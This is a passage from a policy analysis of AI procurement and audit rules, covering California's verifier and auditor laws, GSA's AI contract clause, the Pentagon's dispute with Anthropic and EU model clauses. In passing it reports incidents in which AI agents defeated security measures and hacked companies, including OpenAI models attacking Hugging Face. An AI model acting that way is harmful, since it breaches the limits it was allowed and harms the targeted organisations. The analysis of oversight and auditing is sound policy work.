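The two laws set the agency deadlines of January 2028 and January 2029. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) shortened both on 18 September, citing incidents in which AI agents defeated security measures and hacked other companies.

| | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria for verifiers (SB 813) | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
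| Register of auditors (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but won't have to. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, and both of its dates fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

The order also called for advice on stronger rules, such as placing verifiers inside developers' laboratories and having them check the safety documents that developers already file. The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposes giving the state power to order an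 emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

These proposals need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on it in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Illinois has already enacted part of what is proposed, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

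Compulsory testing during training would close a gap in SB 813, whose criteria for verifiers refer to a model "in operation". If a verifier starts work only after release, customers may already be using a dangerous ability by the time the verifier finds it.

### Would these auditors be independent enough?

The table sets the two Californian laws against the conditions under which inspections worked in the earlier trials.

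| Condition | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone other than the inspected firm chooses the inspector | Not required | Not required |
| Someone else pays | The developer may pay market rates, but pay can't depend on the result | The audited company may pay a reasonable fee |
| A second team repeats the measurements | Not required | Not required, though auditors must keep their records for ten years |
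| An inspector who reports falsely faces a penalty | The state can suspend or end its designation | The state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general |
| A firm that does badly faces a penalty | None in this law | Depends on the law that the audit concerns |

SB 813 bans tying a verifier's pay to its findings, which stops the crudest abuse, but verifiers still know that an unfavorable report could lose them next year's contract. Making verification compulsory wouldn't remove this pressure, since Gujarat's ordinary pollution audits were compulsory and still unreliable.

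The threat of removal from the register could do more to deter false reports, if officials use it. In the earlier example, an auditor with $1 million in future fees at stake expected to lose only $500,000 by lying. If the chance of exposure stayed at 5% but exposure also meant removal and a further $20 million in lost work, the expected loss would rise to $1.5 million and honesty would be the better choice. AB 1405 also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, which should raise the chance of exposure. Still, nobody is required to repeat the auditor's tests, so a false report that no insider discloses may never come to light.

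Verifiers can depend on developers for more than fees. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of access to an OpenAI model for the work, which OpenAI provided free. The model came from the same family as one involved in the attack. A verifier that needs this much free access may hesitate to offend the developer providing it, though this doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and the access may have made a more thorough investigation possible. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether a verifier has any "operational" dependence on the developer, and it will have to decide whether free access counts.

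Verifiers placed inside the laboratories could watch tests as they happen, which no later audit can do. They would also work beside the same engineers every day, so the verifiers should probably rotate, given what Short and colleagues found about returning auditors.

The agency can still add much of what is missing. SB 813 sets only minimum criteria, so by May 2027 the agency could require verifiers to accept random repeat tests by a second team. Buyers don't have to wait for the agency, because SB 813 doesn't stop a state department or a group of banks from choosing a designated verifier themselves, paying it from a common fund, and making the developer's cooperation a condition of sale.

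## What government contracts now demand of AI vendors

A contract clause binds every vendor that signs it, whereas California's verifiers work only when somebody hires them. Clauses are good evidence of what a buyer cares about, because each extra demand may drive away a bidder or raise the price. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, made its AI clause (552.239-7001) compulsory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the first draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define federal contractors' obligations when they supply AI.

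### When the GSA clause applies

The clause applies when the government buys a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its own systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. So it covers a chatbot that answers letters for a benefits agency, but not normally a consultant who uses a chatbot in the office to draft a report for that agency.

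The clause also covers AI features in office software. City officials had complained that AI often reached them as an update to software they already used. Federal contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to, so it still won't cover some of these updates.

The prime contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, but only if they handle government data themselves. The clause therefore covers a developer whose servers process the agency's queries, but not one whose open-weight model runs on an integrator's servers. The prime contractor need only use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and it can show compliance by providing their attestations and records of its own checks.

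According to Will, GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its rulebook, and the deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

### Data protection, neutrality and safety

The table sorts the main duties in the October version by what they protect.

| Purpose | What the vendor must do or accept | Standard or deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection | Limit hosting and support firms' access to government data | Only what the contract requires |
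| Data protection | Delete government data and custom-trained models, and document the deletion | When the contract ends |
| Neutrality | Design and train the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Neutrality | Supply documents and test methods related to "unbiased AI principles" | On request |
| Safety | Report a change that weakens the model's safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying it |
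| Safety | Let the agency try a new model before the old one disappears | "Reasonable efforts" to give 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one |
| Safety | Summarise the steps an AI agent took | As far as the system records them |
| All three | Report a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours |
| All three | Let the government test the model or suspend its use | At any time |

The data duties go furthest, protecting even information about how the government uses a model. If staff at one agency suddenly asked a chatbot hundreds of questions about a single foreign port, the number and timing of the questions could reveal an operation even if no single question did. GSA added a definition of "government usage context" to cover records like these. The definition closely follows a test Tillipman had proposed in July.

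The seven-day notice is the contract requirement closest to frontier safety. A vendor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias or makes answers less truthful. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm found. Because the seven days start only when the vendor identifies the change, an agency could be using the weakened model for weeks before it is notified. A vendor that never retests its model after an update may never identify such a change, and so would have nothing to report.

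The notice also sets each model's own past behavior as the only baseline. If a chatbot's refusal rate for requests to help with a cyberattack fell from 99% to 80%, its developer would probably have to report the drop, while a developer whose chatbot has always refused half of such requests would have nothing to report.

The trial period for new models is also not guaranteed when another company controls the old model's retirement. The contractor then only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange early access to the replacement. A contractor that integrates another developer's model can't promise more, because the developer decides when to retire it.

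The 72-hour deadline is for violations of the clause. Both GSA drafts also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Federal law defines these incidents roughly as threats to information or to the computer systems that hold it, so a stolen file counts, but a chatbot explaining how to make a poison may not.

None of these duties requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect its own model weights from theft, or supervise how its staff use an unreleased model. The March draft was broader in most respects, but it did not require any of these either.

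### Testing, suspension and penalties

The government's right to test resembles the back-checks in Gujarat. An agency can run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use, to check for bias, untruthfulness, safety problems or anything else it chooses. The vendor neither picks nor pays the tester. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that under the June draft, the agency could keep its test questions secret unless it cited bias as grounds for acting against the vendor. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass, but it also makes an unfair result harder to dispute.

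Gujarat's back-checks happened every season, whereas an agency might never use its right to test. Most agencies would need help from GSA and the testing centre CAISI to use it well. An agency's tests, like AIUC-1's, would cover the finished product and not everything the underlying model can do.

The power to suspend use of the model is the strongest term in the clause. As worded, it also lets an agency suspend a model for reasons unrelated to danger.

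The financial penalty is modest. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25% of the order, or $2.5 million on a $10 million order. In the earlier hypothetical example, a $15 million penalty kept the careless vendor from faking compliance as long as the agency caught at least 38% of fakers. With a $2.5 million penalty, the agency would have to catch at least 76%. A vendor that knowingly lied in an attestation would risk far more under the False Claims Act.

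### What changed between March and October

| Subject | March draft | June draft | October clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the AI | "Any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on the vendor's policies | Only the purposes in the contract | March terms not restored |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | The vendor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" at accurate and objective answers |
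| Suppliers | The prime contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four kinds of provider | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| AI in office software | Covered | Common products excluded | Covered if the AI is a material feature |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", but it would not have required vendors to retrain models or alter their weights. Refusals trained into a model could therefore have stayed, while those that depended on a separate filter or the terms of use would have had to be removed. This would have given developers who wanted to keep their limits a reason to build them into the model.

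The same draft already required seven-day notice of weakened safeguards. The two terms are consistent if GSA wanted to know what every safeguard did and decide for itself which ones applied to government work.

GSA dropped the licence and the ban on refusals in June, but made the neutrality duty stricter. Under the March draft, a contractor could have defended itself by showing that it had made commercial efforts. The June draft required it to ensure that the model was truthful and didn't favour "ideological dogma", including through the choice of training data. That is hard to guarantee because people disagree about which answers are neutral, and an integrator has little control over how someone else trained the model.

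*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the technology companies that objected to the neutrality terms, the possible exclusion of open-source AI and other points. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also opposed the neutrality terms, so we can't tell from GSA's later retreat whose objections persuaded it.

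GSA's retreat from its earlier drafts was incomplete, because a July 2025 executive order still tells agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA cut its list of those principles but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, welcomed tests for bias but worried that officials could use that phrase to reject views they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause still left officials some room to coerce vendors, though much less than the drafts had.

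The terms on testing, replacement models and weakened safeguards remained largely unchanged from March to October. Vendors may have accepted them because they add little burden. Developers can report findings from evaluations they already run on each new version, and will seldom have anything to report if they don't run them.

### Other federal demands

GSA was partly carrying out White House instructions. In April 2025, the budget office set the general policy in two memoranda. In M-25-21, it told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects. In M-25-22, which covers buying, it told them to favour American products, avoid depending on a single vendor and control how vendors use government data. Later guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the unbiased AI principles to their purchasing policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White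 House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

M-25-21 is the closest of these to a safety-testing rule, but it makes the agency responsible for the testing and covers only the agency's own use of the AI. A benefits office, for example, would test whether a system wrongly rejects claims but would have no reason to test whether the model could help somebody attack a power station.

The June 2026 order on frontier models addresses severe risks through a voluntary scheme, but the clause GSA finished more than three months later does not require vendors to take part. Agencies could still make participation a condition of sale through individual solicitations, as Tillipman predicts. Researchers could look for this by checking whether agencies start to give bidders credit for having taken part.

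In Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering, poisoned training data and stolen models. The framework also covers source code and model weights, for which ISO/IEC 42001 has no dedicated control. The Pentagon must then apply the framework to its contractors through its purchasing rules, and may build on existing schemes such as CMMC.

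Developers have their own reasons to prevent theft of their model weights, which should help this practice spread. A developer also can't easily protect the weights for only one customer, because a thief who steals the copy that serves the public gets the same model. The main doubt is how soon this will happen, since the act lets the Pentagon set the security level, and the Pentagon's CMMC scheme was slow to arrive.

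### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's best-known demand of an AI vendor was for fewer limits on use, whereas Section 1513 calls for more protection. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply Claude for military work. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, and in late February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

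Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied mainly to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label ended Anthropic's own contract and also restricted other defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon said it had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human control. It objected to a supplier having a say in how the armed forces use a tool, arguing that elected leaders and the law should decide this and that a commander can't stop during an operation to ask whether a company approves. It also argued that a vendor with strong views about military use might alter or disable its model at a critical moment.

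Anthropic replied that existing models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without a human. It also argued that requiring surveillance to be legal was too weak a limit. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, and AI can combine scattered records into detailed pictures of individual people's lives on a scale lawmakers hadn't considered. Anthropic denied that it could interfere with a model running on the military's classified networks, and said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly.

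The Pentagon has the stronger argument about its freedom to choose a supplier. A buyer that needs a tool without restrictions can buy from a vendor that offers one, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general standard, but said its technical safeguards and the laws cited in the contract ruled out similar uses. The freedom to choose a supplier doesn't justify the label, however. Judge Rita Lin, who temporarily blocked the measures in March, observed that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude.

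Courts ruled differently on two designations made under separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled against the one made under a military procurement law, which defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation relied on a broader procurement law, under which the threat may come from "any person". This difference in wording helps explain why the rulings differed.

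The dispute also tested the Pentagon's leverage as a buyer. In February 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year, so even the full $200 million contract was worth less than 2% of one year's revenue. The threat of losing it didn't make Anthropic change its terms. The Pentagon then imposed a penalty that also threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies, and Anthropic went to court rather than give in. A safety-minded buyer would likely face the same difficulty if it asked a frontier developer for something the developer strongly opposed.

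A week after Trump's order, GSA published its March draft, which made a similar demand for "any lawful" use. If GSA had kept those terms, one department's position would have become standard across the civilian government within months. In an earlier alert, Pullin and colleagues had listed the licence and the ban on refusals among contractors' biggest practical concerns. GSA removed both after the comment period. The open consultation gave critics a chance to object that they didn't have in private negotiations with a single vendor.

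### California's order N-5-26

California has set its own measures and also responded to the federal ones. Governor Newsom's March order tells the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds a designation "improper", state agencies may keep buying from the company, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on AI Procurement*. It is unclear whether "new" covers the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic earlier that month. Still, the order could let a vendor keep selling to California agencies after the federal government punishes it for its restrictions.

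The main part of the order covers what vendors must promise about unlawful content, bias and civil rights. The order calls these promises certifications, but they are attestations, because vendors would "attest to and explain" their own policies and safeguards (Ropes & Gray, *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework*, 2026).

Requiring vendors to explain a safeguard is still better than having them tick a box. If a vendor wrote that its image generator blocks sexual images of real people, an official could try a few prompts before signing. If it wrote only that it "takes bias seriously", the official would have nothing specific to test, which is also true of many of the FactSheets.

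California's order N-5-26 gave two state departments until 28 July to recommend new certifications, which the state "may" add to its contracting process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California issued Order on artificial intelligence procurement standards* (2026). In the preamble to his September order, Newsom credited his 2023 order with producing purchasing guidelines, training rules and pilot projects, but for N-5-26 he described only the instruction (Governor of California). That doesn't prove the departments missed their deadline, but it gives vendors no reason to think new minimum requirements are already in force. Newsom's successor could also choose not to act on the recommendations.

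Ropes & Gray consider the order legally modest, while Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) suggests that its standards could work like regulation for companies that want to sell to the state. Both can be right, because the order only calls for recommendations, but minimum standards based on them would bind every vendor that wanted California's business.

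Another part of the order could have more effect on vendors' behaviour. It calls for changes to the rules on suspending contractors, so that the state doesn't deal with firms that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance (DLA Piper, 2026). A company can't meet this condition by writing a better policy. But because the condition depends on a court ruling, it would apply only years after the harm, and a company that settled every case might never trigger it.

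### The European Union's model clauses

In 2025 an expert group working with the European Commission published an updated set of model contract terms that European public buyers can use when buying AI. The full version is for high-risk systems and commits the vendor to meeting the AI Act's main requirements for them, while a lighter version is for other systems. Buyers attach the terms to an ordinary contract, which has to cover matters such as price and liability.

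For a high-risk system, much of this repeats duties that the seller owes, or will owe, under the Act, but the contract lets the buyer enforce them without waiting for a regulator. For example, a city that finds its recruitment software inaccurate could demand that the seller fix it.

The lighter version could do more to spread a practice, because it includes terms on documentation and oversight where the Act requires much less. A small town that would never have thought to request an AI system's test records can copy the request from the model clauses. But the clauses are voluntary, and they concern a particular system in a particular use, so like M-25-21 they would reveal little about whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

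### Whose priorities spread

These texts mostly support Tillipman's view that contracts are good at getting suppliers to do what the government wants. GSA's clause protects the government's data, the Pentagon wanted freedom of action, and California asked about the rights of its residents. Buyers asked mainly about harm to themselves or to the people they answer to. Apart from the notice of weakened safeguards and the protection of model weights, these governments have hardly used their purchasing power to protect anyone else.

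Vendors also changed what buyers asked for. GSA weakened its neutrality terms after companies and campaigners objected, and Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost its federal business as a result. Procurement therefore spreads a buyer's priorities only as far as vendors will accept them. Large vendors can refuse terms and absorb the lost business, but the small integrators that resell their models usually can't.

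The neutrality duty could affect a vendor's other customers, for better or worse, even though it is loosely worded and may not be the duty GSA cared about most. GSA asks vendors to "design, train, and configure" their models for objective answers, and training affects every customer, whereas vendors can confine the data duties to one contract. Researchers could test for this wider effect by putting the same political and scientific questions to the public and government versions of models released before and after October 2026. If only the government versions changed, vendors would have met the duty with separate instructions or filters, and the public would be using much the same model as before.
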